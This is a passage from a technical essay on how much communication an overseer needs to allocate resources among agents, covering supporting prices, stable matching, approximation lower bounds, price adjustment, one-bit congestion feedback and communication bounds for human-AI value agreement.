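The mix-and-match test from the two-agent example explains why these goals qualify. Suppose a message proves x right, but in some other state R′ where the agents would accept the sets Cᵢ, a group objects to x and proposes y. Every member prefers y to x in R′, so y is not in any member's Cᵢ. For each member, some ranking that fits the message must therefore put y above x. Every combination of rankings that fit the message is a possible state, so in one of these states every member ranks y above x. The group would object to x in that state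 too, which contradicts the assumption that the message proves x right.

In this table, a plan is efficient if no other plan is strictly better for every agent. This is slightly weaker than the usual definition used earlier, under which a plan also fails if another plan helps one agent and leaves the rest as well off. The usual definition is not monotonic, because a plan can stop being efficient without moving down in anyone's ranking. Suppose agent 1 prefers x and agent 2 prefers y, so both plans are efficient. If agent 1 becomes indifferent, x has not moved down in either ranking, but switching to y would now help agent 2 without hurting agent 1. The two definitions coincide when agents can pay each other, because agent 2 could then share some of its gain with agent 1, leaving both strictly better off.

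### How small can a budget set be?

For intersection-monotonic goals, the overseer can find the least revealing proofs by starting with any budget sets that prove the plan is right. It then shrinks each agent's set in turn until removing anything more would invalidate the proof.

| | Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan a** | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| **Plan b** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
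| **Plan c** | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Plan a has the highest total. At the start, each agent's budget set contains every combination of plan and payment that the agent likes no better than plan a with no payment. Agent 1 would lose 2 by moving from plan a to plan b, so its set includes plan b with a payment to it of up to 2. Agent 2 would gain 3 by moving from plan a to plan c, so its set includes plan c only if it pays at least 3.

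| | With plan b | With plan c |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 at the start** | Receives at most 2 | Receives at most 5 |
| **Agent 1 after shrinking** | Pays at least 1 | Receives at most 3 |
| **Agent 2 throughout** | Receives at most 1 | Pays at least 3 |

The proof works as long as every deal, meaning a combination of plan and payment, is in at least one agent's set. If a deal were in neither set, both agents might prefer it to plan a without the overseer finding out. With plan b, agent 2's set contains every deal in which agent 2 receives 1 or less, so agent 1's set needs only those in which agent 1 pays more than 1. With plan c, agent 2's set contains every deal in which agent 2 pays at least 3, so agent 1's set needs only those in which agent 1 receives 3 or less.

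Agent 1 now only has to confirm that it would gain at most 1 from plan b and lose at least 3 from plan c. Its exact losses of 2 and 5 stay private. Any deal removed from Agent 2's set would be in neither set, so Agent 2's set cannot shrink and the algorithm stops.

If the overseer shrinks agent 2's set first, agent 2 confirms only that it would gain at most 2 from plan b and at most 5 from plan c, while agent 1's set keeps its original size. The overseer can therefore choose which agent reveals less. This can also save effort if one agent needs a lot of work to determine its own valuations.

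If the overseer accepts any plan whose total is within 1 of the highest, there can be a gap of 1 between the two sets. Agent 1's set can then shrink further, until it includes only paying at least 2 with plan b or receiving at most 2 with plan c.

When goods are divisible and preferences are smooth and convex, the same algorithm leads to competitive prices. Each agent's budget set shrinks until its boundary is flat, and all agents face the same price for each good.

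### Constraints without money

In a stable matching of workers to firms, budget sets are lists of possible partners. The least revealing proofs of stability put each worker-firm pair that is not matched on exactly one of two lists. Either the worker confirms that it does not prefer the firm to its employer, or the firm confirms that it does not want the worker, even in place of some of its current staff. A firm may care about whole teams, but Segal shows that the message only needs to list individual pairs, which makes it far shorter than a list of all possible teams.

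Many cities assign pupils to schools with deferred acceptance, a procedure that finds a stable matching. Gonczarowski and Thomas (2022), in *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms*, consider pupils who already know their priority at every school. The overseer can then broadcast one cutoff per school, and each pupil goes to their favourite school among those whose cutoff they meet. With 20 schools, 20 cutoffs are enough for any number of pupils.

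Top trading cycles, another procedure, aims for a matching that applicants could not improve by exchanging places. When there are many more applicants than schools, telling everyone their places takes a number of bits that grows at least with the square of the number of schools. Under either procedure, the overseer can use short cutoffs to tell applicants where to go, but proving that the matching was calculated correctly takes a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to the number of applicants.

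The simplest constraint is a single list of permitted options for everyone. *No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) shows that such a list can lead agents to a given feasible assignment exactly when no agent envies another, meaning that none prefers another's option to its own. If all agents choose from the same list, each could have chosen what any other has, so none has reason for envy. Conversely, if there is no envy, the overseer can permit just the options in the assignment, and each agent will be content with its own. For example, if n people share a pie and each wants as much as possible, limiting each to 1/n of it leads them to divide it equally.

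A shared list fails when two agents have the same strict ranking but must choose different things. If two programs both prefer the same time slot on a machine that can run only one of them, any list that includes the slot leads both to choose it. If the list leaves that slot out, both choose the best slot that remains.

Even a shared list that works can be wasteful. In one of Richter and Rubinstein's examples, two agents choose among five houses and both like house a best. The largest workable list leaves out house a, so the agents take their different second choices and house a stays empty, although either agent would rather have it. Anderson and Duanmu (2025) generalise this model so that each agent can have a different list and agents can care about one another's choices.

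Prices do not always keep agents from making conflicting choices either. When each seller has one item, several buyers may choose the same seller even at prices that support an efficient allocation (Vaccari 2026, *Market tallies*). Vaccari adds certified capacities and a rule that assigns buyers when too many apply. Segal's messages avoid the problem because they specify each agent's part of the plan as well as its budget set.

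### Private messages

When agents divide goods, each must learn its own budget set even if messages are private. The second theorem explains why and extends the result to every intersection-monotonic goal. The messages an agent has sent and received fit some set of rankings it might have. From these rankings, the agent can construct its set Cᵢ without knowing what the others were told.

The overseer's own message can still be very short. For example, if an agent has reported its whole ranking, the overseer only needs to tell it its part of the plan, because the agent's budget set then contains everything it ranked no higher than that part.

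Private channels can hide each agent's budget set from the others. In a public exchange, everyone can work out every agent's budget set, so the agents usually learn more about one another than the plan alone would reveal, as Segal notes.

### Is everything a price?

A sceptic could object that "price" is now so broad a term that the theory has very little content. Prices may differ for every agent and every plan, and the budget sets may not involve prices at all. Nisan and Segal concede that anyone who knows all the valuations can trivially construct supporting prices, by setting each agent's price for each plan equal to that agent's valuation of it. They argue that their theorem still adds something, because any procedure that finds the efficient plan must reveal such prices, even one designed to avoid full reporting.

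The breadth of the definition also matters less once the overseer has chosen a goal and knows what preferences are possible. The shrinking algorithm then determines what form the prices must take, such as one price per good for divisible goods with smooth, convex preferences, or a list of pairs for a stable matching. The overseer can count how many different prices of that form it might need, which gives a lower bound on the message's length.

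Still, the objection is right that such prices can be long. If agents can value whole plans in any way, prices are set separately for each agent and plan. In the three-plan example, the message contains two numbers besides the name of the plan, but one agent could also report all the differences between its valuations with two numbers. In general, proving a plan efficient in this setting takes as many numbers as full reports from all the agents except one. Prices of this kind therefore save very little communication, and Hayek's argument for prices depended on their being short.

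The theorem also does not imply that asking agents what they would choose at various prices is a good way to find a plan. Nisan and Segal (2004), in *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries*, construct a problem in which this works very badly. In a version with 30 items, two agents each receive 15. Each agent values its share at 1 in more than half of the roughly 155 million possible splits and at 0 in the rest, so there must be at least one split in which both agents value their shares at 1.

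To find a split that satisfies both agents, the overseer divides the list of splits in half, and each agent reports how many splits in each half would satisfy it. In at least one half, the two counts add up to more than the number of splits in that half, so some split there must satisfy both agents. The overseer keeps that half and repeats the process until one split remains, which takes fewer than 3,000 bits of communication. An overseer who asks only what each agent would choose at given prices may need more than 77 million questions to do any better than giving everything to one agent, because each answer identifies only one bundle and so rules out very little.

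Both of Segal's theorems also apply only when the overseer must be certain that its decision is right. Suppose 1,000 agents each value a public service at 1 with probability 0.6 and at 0 otherwise, and the service costs slightly less than 500. The service is worth providing if at least 500 agents value it. The chance that fewer do is less than one in a billion, so the overseer can provide the service without asking anyone. To prove the decision right, the overseer would have to name 500 agents who are each willing to pay 1. Segal's lower bound implies that any procedure that finds such a proof at least half the time must communicate more than 360 bits.

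## How fast does the message grow as the problem gets harder?

When agents divide goods such as processor time and memory, each additional good adds only one number per agent to the message. The message can grow much faster when the goods are indivisible items whose value depends on what comes with them. An agent may have no use for a graphics processor unless it also gets enough memory, and an agent that has one of two similar data sets may gain nothing from the other. Such an agent can't value a bundle by adding up the values of its items, so it may need a separate value for each of the 2ᴸ − 1 non-empty bundles that L items can form.

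Nisan and Segal prove that if two agents can value bundles of items in any way, a message that proves a division of the items is efficient must reveal a price for every bundle. That means 1,023 prices for 10 items and just over a billion for 30, as many numbers as a bidder would send by reporting a value for every bundle. Each additional item roughly doubles the number of prices.

### One price for every bundle

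An efficient division always comes with supporting prices, but these prices might all come from a short list. To rule this out, Nisan and Segal pair each valuation agent 1 might have with a mirror image for agent 2. If agent 1 values all the items together at V, agent 2 values each bundle at V minus agent 1's value for the remaining items. Every division then has the same total value, V. Here is an example with two items, a and b.

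| Bundle | Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value |
|---|---|---|
| **a alone** | 1 | 4 |
| **b alone** | 2 | 5 |
| **a and b** | 6 | 6 |

Agent 1 values the items mainly as a pair, while agent 2 gets most of the value from either one alone. If agent 1 gets a and agent 2 gets b, the total is 1 + 5 = 6. If they swap, the total is 2 + 4 = 6, and giving both items to one agent also yields 6.

Suppose a message proposes giving both items to agent 1. Item b adds 5 to agent 1's value, so agent 1 accepts only if giving up b would save it at most 5. Agent 2 also values b at 5, so it accepts only if b would cost it at least 5. For the message to be a proof, agent 1's saving must be at least as large as agent 2's price, because otherwise moving b to agent 2 might benefit both agents without the overseer finding out. Both amounts must therefore be exactly 5.

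The same argument fixes the price of every other bundle, so agent 1's prices have to equal its valuation: 1 for a, 2 for b and 6 for the pair. Any price list in which larger bundles cost at least as much as the smaller ones they contain is the only supporting list in some state of this kind. The mirrored states therefore form a fooling set with 2ᴸ − 1 dimensions. (Calsamiglia's single divisible good needs an infinite message for the same reason.)

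For two agents, one-sided reporting achieves this lower bound. For more than two, full reports from all but one agent are enough, but Nisan and Segal leave the exact minimum open.

### Settling for a share of the value

An overseer might accept a worse division to shorten the message. The simplest way is to give all the items to the agent who values the whole collection most, which takes one number per agent. No agent values a part of the collection more than the whole, so with N agents this achieves at least 1/N of the highest possible total, or half with two agents.

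Nisan and Segal show that with two agents, any guarantee above one half needs at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items. In their hard case, a bundle with fewer than half of the items is worth 0, one with more than half is worth 1, and each bundle with exactly half can be worth either.

The mix-and-match test shows why this case is hard. Take two different valuations of this kind for agent 1, v and w, and pair each with its mirror image for agent 2 to get two states. If both states produced the same message, so would the two mixed states, which pair v with the mirror image of w and w with the mirror image of v. The overseer would then choose the same division in both mixed states. But any division's total values in the two mixed states add up to 2.

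Because v and w differ on some half-sized bundle, at least one mixed state has a division worth 1 to each agent, for a total of 2. To guarantee more than half of the best possible total, the overseer must reach 2, since the only lower totals are 0 and 1. That division is worth 0 in the other mixed state, which breaks the guarantee because giving everything to one agent there would be worth 1. So no two of these valuations can share a message.

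With 30 items, the minimum is about 155 million bits. With 40, it is about 138 billion bits, and Nisan and Segal calculate that a typist would need 164 years to send them. Two programs connected by a billion-bit-per-second link would need just over two minutes. But with 60 items they would need almost four years, and a link a thousand times faster would handle only about ten more items in the same time.

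The bound is weaker with more agents. Any guarantee above 1/N requires a number of bits that grows exponentially with L/(2N²), so the result matters most when L is much larger than N². When there are many agents, short procedures can do better than selling all the items together. In one that Nisan and Segal adapt from Lehmann and colleagues, each agent names the bundle with the highest ratio of value to the square root of its number of items. The agent with the highest ratio receives its bundle and leaves, and the others repeat the process with the remaining items.

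This procedure guarantees 1/√L of the best total, where L is the number of items. With 100 items and 20 agents, that is a tenth instead of a twentieth. The agents report at most 210 bundles and their values. The guarantee is still poor, and it shrinks as the number of items grows.

### Valuations that need shorter messages

An overseer who knows in advance what kind of valuations the agents have may need far less communication. The table compares the main cases for two agents dividing L items, where H is the number of ways to choose half of the items.

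| What the overseer knows | To find or prove the best division | To come close |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 2ᴸ − 1 numbers | At least H bits for any guarantee above half |
| **Returns diminish** | At least H − 1 numbers | 2L numbers for half; at least H − 1 bits for more than 1 − 1/(2L) |
| **Items are substitutes** | L prices and the division | A number of bits polynomial in L and log(1/ε) |
| **Items are identical** | At least L numbers | A number of bits proportional to log L for any fixed error |

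When items are substitutes, one price for each of the L items can support an efficient division. Fewer prices are not enough, even if each agent just adds up fixed values for its items. If two agents have the same item values, each item's price must equal that shared value, so all L prices are needed. Nisan and Segal also show how to find a nearly efficient division by treating the search for prices as a linear programming problem. The number of bits this requires grows only polynomially with the number of agents, items and digits of precision.

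With diminishing returns, an item adds less value the more an agent already has. Valuations with substitutes always have this property, but some valuations with diminishing returns lack a set of supporting item prices. This difference makes the message needed for exact efficiency grow exponentially again. In Nisan and Segal's hard case with 30 items, every bundle of up to 14 items is worth 1/15 per item and every bundle of 16 or more is worth 1. Each of the 155 million bundles of 15 items can have its own value between 29/30 and 1, and finding the best division requires knowing these small differences.

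However, the differences matter little to the result. Any even division in this example is worth at least 58/30, and no division is worth more than 2, so an overseer who ignored all 155 million values would lose at most about 3%. Whenever returns diminish, handing out the items one at a time, each to the agent for whom it adds the most value, guarantees at least half of the best total. This takes NL numbers, or 60 for two agents and 30 items.

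Much better guarantees can require far more communication. For 30 items, any procedure that guarantees more than 59/60 of the best total needs about 155 million bits. Nisan and Segal (2006) could not rule out that every fixed share of the best total below 100%, such as 90% or 99%, can be guaranteed with communication that grows only as a power of the number of agents and items.

If the items are identical, each agent cares only about how many it gets. Suppose two agents divide 1,000 of them, and each values the full set at 1. Finding the exact best division requires communicating at least 1,000 real numbers. But each agent can round its values to the nearest 0.01 and report the quantities at which the rounded value rises. Each agent reports at most 100 quantities of 10 bits each, so the two reports take at most 2,000 bits. The total value of the resulting division is at most 0.02 below the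 best possible. With a million items, the reports would take at most 4,000 bits.

Greater precision requires more communication here than with a fixed set of prices. Halving the error doubles the number of steps, while a rounded price needs only one more bit. Nisan and Segal prove that some steep increase is unavoidable. For 1,000 identical items, getting within 1/4,000 of the best total takes at least 999 bits.

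In stable matching, too, a short proof can replace enormous reports. With F firms and W workers, listing which side would refuse each unmatched pair takes about F × W bits, or 100,000 bits for 100 firms and 1,000 workers. Segal shows that any method of proof needs nearly as many bits in the worst case, at least (F − 2)(W − 1), or 97,902 here. One firm's full ranking of all possible groups of workers could take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits.

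Finding a stable matching need not take much more communication than proving that a matching is stable. If each firm has a strict ranking and treats workers as substitutes, deferred acceptance needs at most 3FW proposals, acceptances and rejections in total. In this example, that is at most 300,000 steps of up to 17 bits each, or about 5 million bits.

Such savings depend on structure that connects the options. Segal also considers K unrelated plans, each of which an agent either approves or doesn't. With many agents, finding the plan with the most approvals takes about NK bits in the worst case, as many as asking every agent about every plan. With two agents, either one can use about log₂ K bits to name a plan it approves, but a procedure that always finds a plan both approve, when there is one, takes at least K − 1 bits.

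### When a good guess is enough

All of these bounds concern the worst case. An overseer who knows how likely different valuations are might aim for a good result on average instead, but this does not always reduce the communication needed. Nisan and Segal construct probability distributions for which doing better on average than selling all the items together still takes exponentially many bits. They also find a distribution in which two agents' valuations are independent, yet reaching 99.5% of the expected best total takes exponentially many bits. They do not claim that either kind of distribution is realistic.

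Segal gives two examples where prior knowledge makes communication almost unnecessary. The first, which he calls coercion, is the earlier case of a service for 1,000 agents that costs just under 500. The overseer can provide it without asking anyone.

A proof must name 500 agents who are willing to pay. Since each agent is willing with probability 0.6, any particular group of 500 is willing with probability 0.6⁵⁰⁰. The overseer therefore needs a very large number of possible messages to have a good chance that one of them is true. In general, if k agents must be willing to pay and each is willing with probability π, a proof that succeeds with probability h takes at least

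k log₂(1/π) + log₂ h bits.

For a million agents and a cost of just under 500,000, this is about 368,000 bits. Providing the service without asking still requires no communication, and the chance of a mistake is even smaller than with 1,000 agents.

Coercion is only as reliable as the overseer's prior knowledge. If the true probability were 0.45 instead of 0.6, the service for 1,000 agents would be worth its cost less than 0.1% of the time, but the overseer would still provide it. Asking 400 randomly chosen agents one yes-or-no question each would distinguish these two probabilities with an error rate of roughly 0.1%. If the probability were 0.6 but the service cost about 600, an overseer who didn't ask would be right only about half the time, because the number of agents who value the service would be about equally likely to fall above or below 600.

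In Segal's second example, authority, one agent chooses the plan. Suppose two agents must agree on one of 2⁴⁰ plans (about a trillion), such as the possible settings of 40 switches. Each plan is worth 1 to each agent with probability 2⁻³⁰ and 0 otherwise, independently across plans and agents. On average, agent 1 values 1,024 of the plans, and it can name one of them with 40 bits. The chance that any plan is worth 1 to both agents is about one in a million, so agent 1's choice is almost always efficient.

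To prove the choice efficient, a message has to show that no plan would satisfy both agents. For each of the trillion plans, it must identify an agent who can confirm that the plan is worth nothing to that agent. Any fixed assignment of plans to agents is correct with a probability of only about e⁻¹⁰²⁴. A proof that succeeds at least half the time therefore takes more than 1,470 bits, compared with 40 bits for agent 1's choice. The gap widens as the number of plans grows, and can become exponential.

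Segal connects this example with the economists Ronald Coase and Herbert Simon, who saw firms as places where authority replaces prices. One reason, for Coase, is the cost of finding out what the prices are. In this example, finding them out takes a lot of communication and brings almost no benefit, because the agents almost never have a plan that suits them both.

Letting one agent decide everything can also be the best practical choice when much better plans exist. In one of Nisan and Segal's distributions for two agents, some division of the items always satisfies both, but the number of bits needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of items. Giving everything to one agent yields only half of the possible value, and no short procedure does noticeably better on average. An overseer who sees one agent deciding everything can't tell from this alone whether the agents are missing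 a better plan.

### Agreement over many tasks

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) sets out the model of agreement mentioned earlier, with N agents, human and AI, and M tasks. Task j has Dⱼ possible states, and a function fⱼ gives each state a score between 0 and 1. For example, the states might be situations in which an AI system gives an answer, and the score might measure how harmless the answer is.

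The agents do not know the true state. Each starts with its own probabilities for the states and private information that rules some states out. They exchange their current estimates of the score and update their beliefs after each message. The process succeeds if, on every task, any two agents' estimates differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. This criterion requires agreement but not accuracy, so agents who share a mistaken estimate also satisfy it.

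Nayebi proves that for some scores and initial beliefs, every procedure needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M N² log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of tasks doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Reducing the permitted difference from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. In the hard case Nayebi uses in the 2025 version of the proof, the agents start with the same uniform beliefs, so the required communication does not come from initial disagreement.

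Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. However, the bound is only linear in the number of tasks, M. It becomes exponential if M is exponential, for example if there are as many tasks as states and the number of states is exponentially large. M could be much smaller if a few principles settle most cases. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a short list of values instead of trying to specify all of them.

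Other exponential terms come from the number of states. If n yes-or-no features describe a task, it has D = 2ⁿ states, which is over a billion for 30 features. Nayebi gives a procedure with which perfectly rational agents agree after a number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term comes from reconciling the agents' different initial beliefs. The lower bound above does not contain D, so it does not show that every procedure needs this term. Nayebi proves a lower bound containing D only for procedures that first build a common set of initial beliefs in a particular way, and in which each bit changes the likelihoods by a limited factor. In that bound, D is multiplied by ν, the distance between the agents' initial beliefs, so the term is zero if they start with the same beliefs.

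The numbers are much larger when agents have limited computing power. Nayebi considers agents that can't calculate their estimates exactly and instead simulate one another by drawing samples. To interpret a message, an agent samples situations that could have led to it, and each earlier message adds another layer of samples. The running time that Nayebi proves sufficient is therefore exponential in the number of states, agents and tasks. Even for two agents with the same initial beliefs, one task and ε = δ = 1/2, it is about 10 to the power of 19 trillion steps if their conversation must also roughly resemble one between perfect reasoners.

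This figure is an upper bound on one method's computing time. It makes the method's guarantee useless in practice, but a different method might be much faster. Nayebi also proves a lower bound for the sampling method, using two agents whose beliefs differ only about an extremely rare event. If the difference is as small as e⁻ᴰ, the agents need on the order of eᴰ samples to detect it.

Such a small difference hardly affects the average score, so these agents' estimates would nearly always be close enough without any sampling. But a good average is not enough when the rare event could be catastrophic, so finding it then matters. Nayebi reasonably infers that overseers should focus on the cases most important for safety instead of sampling all cases evenly.

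Participants in a discussion of *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a post about these results, disagreed about whether AI models already acquire most of the necessary information in pretraining, when they learn from huge collections of text. One side argued that the lower bound still applies, because the model must receive the bits at some point. The other replied that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Both points can be true. The important quantity for an overseer is how much it must still communicate after pretraining, and a worst-case bound over all possible scores and beliefs does not determine this for any particular model.

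An overseer may also be unable to make the distinctions on which an agent's plan depends. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, models this with a sender and a receiver that see the same observations but have different amounts of memory. Each treats two histories of observations as equivalent if no controller with its memory could observe a difference in what follows. If the sender distinguishes five classes of history and the receiver only two, and all classes are equally common, the sender needs about log₂(5/2) ≈ 1.3 bits per step. Below that rate, some of the sender's intentions are lost whatever code it uses. In a small simulated environment where the sender distinguished 781 classes and the receiver 289, the predicted threshold was 1.4 bits per step, and errors fell sharply near it. When some classes are much more common than others, the required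 rate can be up to 19 times lower. Nixon compares the threshold with human feedback in AI training, where a choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit, but that feedback goes from the human to the AI and the threshold applies to messages in the other direction.

Nixon acknowledges that estimating the number of classes for real systems is an open problem, so Nixon's model can't yet give a required rate for a particular person and AI model. Nayebi's bounds depend on the number of separate tasks, the number of states and the distance between initial beliefs, none of which Nayebi measures for a real team.

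## How can an overseer find the right signal with a few bits per round?

A price that supports the best plan may take only a few bits to send, but an overseer that doesn't know the agents' valuations can't calculate it. For a single divisible resource, the overseer can find the price by trial and error. It announces a price, adds up what the agents ask for, and raises the price if the total is more than the supply or lowers it if the total is less. Economists call this tâtonnement, French for "groping".

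### Adjusting a price

Suppose the overseer has C units of processor time and wants the division with the highest total value, Σ uᵢ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is agent i's share and only agent i knows its valuation uᵢ. The shares may add up to at most C. The Lagrangian, a standard tool for maximising under a limit, replaces the limit with a charge of p for every unit above C and a credit of p for every unit below it:

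L(x, p) = Σ uᵢ(xᵢ) − p(Σ xᵢ − C) = Σ [uᵢ(xᵢ) − pxᵢ] + pC.

In the second form, each bracket contains only one agent's share, so for any given p, each agent can maximise its own bracket without knowing anything about the others. The charge p acts as a price, and the share that maximises the bracket is the agent's demand at that price.

Let D(p) be the value of L when every agent chooses its demand. D(p) is never below the best total value, because a division that stays within the limit can only earn a credit. The overseer therefore looks for the price at which D(p) is lowest. If every agent values each further unit less than the last, this minimum equals the best total value, and the demands at that price are the best division. The slope of D at p is C minus the total demand, so moving downhill means raising the price when demand exceeds C:

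new p = max(0, p + γ × (total demand − C)).

γ sets the step size. The overseer needs to know only the total demand, which it may be able to measure without asking the agents anything.

For example, suppose three agents have valuations uᵢ = wᵢ log xᵢ with weights of 1, 2 and 2, and let C = 10 and γ = 0.05. An extra unit is worth wᵢ/xᵢ to agent i, so the agent asks for units until wᵢ/xᵢ equals the price p, which gives a demand of wᵢ/p. At a starting price of 1, the total demand is 5, so the next price is 1 + 0.05 × (5 − 10) = 0.75.

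| Round | Price | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3, each | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| **2** | 0.750 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| **3** | 0.583 | 1.71 | 3.43 | 8.57 |
| **4** | 0.512 | 1.95 | 3.91 | 9.77 |
| **5** | 0.500 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 9.99 |

The best division is 2, 4 and 4, at a price of 0.5. The overseer can also tell when it is close enough to stop. If the total demand T is below C, the division's value is at most p(C − T) below that of the best one, because D(p) exceeds the division's value by that amount. In round 4 this limit is 0.512 × 0.23, or about 0.12. The actual totals are 6.12 in round 4 and 6.24 for the best division.

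The price settles this quickly because the step size γ suits the example. Near the right price, each round multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − 20γ, which is zero when γ = 0.05. With γ = 0.01, each round removes only about a fifth of the error. With γ = 0.15, the price goes 1, 0.25, 1.75, 0.68, 0.28 and never settles. The best step size depends on how strongly demand reacts to the price, which the overseer usually doesn't know at the start.

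No step size helps if no right price exists. In the earlier example of two 60-hour jobs competing for 100 processor hours, the price keeps crossing 1, the price at which both agents stop asking for time. The lowest value of D(p) is 100, but the best possible total is 60.

The derivation also assumes that agents take the price as given. Barreto, Mojica-Nava and Quijano (2014) study electricity customers who pay the average cost of generation and foresee their own effect on it. In *Incentives-Based Mechanism for Efficient Demand Response Programs*, they prove that such customers can use up to twice the efficient amount. They propose a scheme of incentive payments in which a central agent broadcasts only the total demand, one number per resource. Each customer uses that number and the payment scheme to calculate its best consumption. The payments may need an outside subsidy.

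### One bit of feedback

If the overseer rounds each price to 10 bits, five rounds take 50 bits of broadcast. It can use fewer if the agents keep track of the price themselves. Suppose everyone knows that the right price lies between 0 and 1. The agents first respond to a price of 0.5. The overseer then broadcasts one bit, "up" or "down", and every agent moves to the middle of the remaining interval. Ten bits narrow the price to an interval 1/1,024 wide, so the search takes no more broadcast bits than stating the final price to the same precision. This works because demand for a single resource falls as its price rises. With several resources, a change in one price can shift demand for the others, and the right price for a resource may move back into an interval the overseer has already ruled out.

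Computer networks can use one-bit feedback without setting a price. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) considers computers that send data through the same bottleneck. The network sets a bit in the header of data packets to 1 if the total load is above a target and to 0 otherwise. The computers don't know the target, the total load, or how many other computers there are. The aim is to keep the load near the target and divide it equally among the computers.

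Under the rule that Chiu and Jain recommend, each agent adds a fixed amount to its load after a 0 and multiplies its load by a fixed factor below 1 after a 1. Suppose the target for the total load is 10, two agents start with loads of 1 and 7, and each agent either adds 1 or halves its load. Their loads go from (1, 7) to (2, 8) and then (3, 9). The total is now 12, which is above the target, so both agents halve their loads to (1.5, 4.5). The gap between the loads stays at 6 during the additions and falls to 3 with the halving. Three more additions bring the loads to (4.5, 7.5), and the next halving brings them to (2.25, 3.75), which reduces the gap to 1.5. After about 40 rounds, the gap is less than 0.01.

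Other simple rules fail to equalize the agents' loads. If agents increase and decrease their loads by fixed amounts, the gap between them never changes, and if they use fixed factors instead, the ratio never changes. Chiu and Jain prove that for linear rules that use only this bit, the decrease must be purely multiplicative and the increase must include a fixed amount. A purely additive increase reaches equal shares fastest.

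With so little feedback, the load never settles. In the example, the total keeps cycling through 6, 8, 10 and 12. Smaller adjustments shrink the cycles but slow the approach to equal shares. If the agents add 0.1 and cut by 10%, the total ends up between 9 and 10.2, but the gap takes about 370 rounds to fall below 0.01. Chiu and Jain leave open how much a few more bits of feedback would help. Their proofs assume that all agents receive the same bit at the same time and react before the next one, and they warn that convergence is no longer guaranteed when delays differ greatly.

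Equal shares may also be the wrong goal. With the weights of 1, 2 and 2 from the price example, equal shares of 10/3 have a total value of 6.02, below the best total of 6.24. The same bit can lead to the best proportions if each agent increases its load in proportion to its weight, so agents 2 and 3 add twice as much as agent 1. Each agent's load divided by its weight then follows the original rule, so these ratios become equal and the loads approach the proportions 1 : 2 : 2.

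Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, extend such rules to large networks with many links. They prove that the loads are stable around an optimum that they call proportionally fair. Switching from this optimum to any other feasible division would give the agents percentage gains that total no more than their percentage losses. The optimum also maximizes total value if every agent's valuation is the logarithm of its share. The proof uses a single quantity for the whole network that keeps improving as the agents adjust, so the loads cannot drift away or cycle forever.

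In this model each link has its own price, called a shadow price, and each agent responds to the sum of the prices along its route. Suppose two links can each carry 12 units. Agent A uses both links, agent B only the first and agent C only the second, and each values its load x at log x. If each link's price is 1/8, A's total price is 1/4 and it sends 4 units, while B and C send 8 each, which fills both links. A sends less because each of its units takes up capacity on two links. It can choose its load from the total price without knowing which link is crowded or which agents share it.

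When agents pay for capacity, they can set their own weights by choosing how much to pay. ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion* summarises Kelly's result that sharing the network's resources in proportion to these payments then maximises total value, provided that agents value each additional unit less than the last.

### An 8-bit price for a team of agents

*Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) uses a broadcast price to ration radio capacity among simulated agents searching a disaster area. The agents must tell one another what they have seen and where they are going, but they share a fixed number of channel uses (units of radio capacity) per second.

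Every second, a base station broadcasts an 8-bit price for capacity. Each agent estimates how much each message it could send would help the team, and selects those whose value exceeds the price of the capacity they would use. It then sends a 16-bit request stating how much capacity it wants and its messages' value per unit of capacity. The base station grants the most valuable requests that fit, then multiplies the price by exp(D/B − 1), where D is the capacity requested and B the capacity available. If the agents request twice what is available, the price rises by a factor of 2.7, and if they request half, it falls by 39%.

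The price keeps the reports short, but it does not ration the capacity by itself. When requests exceed the budget, the base station still decides who may send, and each grant takes another 32 bits. The researchers also tried a central version in which agents reported all their relevant options and the base station calculated the best combination, but the extra reports took up more capacity than they saved.

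The priced system was compared with the most economical of 38 tuned schedules, in which agents report at regular intervals and the base station divides capacity fairly. Each comparison covered 100 new simulated missions with six agents. In the rescue task, where each survivor has a deadline, the target was to save at least 85.8% of survivors. In the search task, it was to find everyone within 76.2 seconds on average.

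| Task and shared budget per second | Result with price | Result with schedule | Channel uses with price | Channel uses with schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rescue, 300** | 88.4% saved | 90.0% saved | 2,100 | 10,000 |
| **Search, 600** | 71.8 seconds | 74.7 seconds | 13,600 | 15,900 |
| **Search, 300** | 76.2 seconds | 71.3 seconds | 15,800 | 15,000 |
| **Search, 150** | Missed target | Missed target | – | – |

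These channel uses are the agents' own transmissions and requests. In the rescue task, the priced system needed 4.8 times fewer of them, or 4.6 times fewer when the base station's broadcasts and grants are included. In the search task, it needed 1.16 times fewer agent transmissions and requests with the largest budget, and the difference was not significant with the middle budget. None of the differences in mission results was significant.

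The saving in the rescue task is large, but it does not measure the effect of the 8-bit price alone, because the agents using the price also chose which messages to send, when to send them and how strongly to protect them against radio errors. The scheduled agents made fewer of these choices.

A broadcast price can work even when agents don't know the exact value of every message. In tests where each agent had its own budget, Rezazadeh and colleagues added random errors to the agents' estimates of these values. Even when estimates were typically wrong by a factor of seven, the system needed 1.3 to 9.6 times fewer channel uses than the schedules. An error changes a decision only if it moves a message's estimated value from one side of the price of sending it to the other, and most messages were worth far more or far less than that price. When the estimates contained no information about the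 message, the system lost its advantage in the basic search task.

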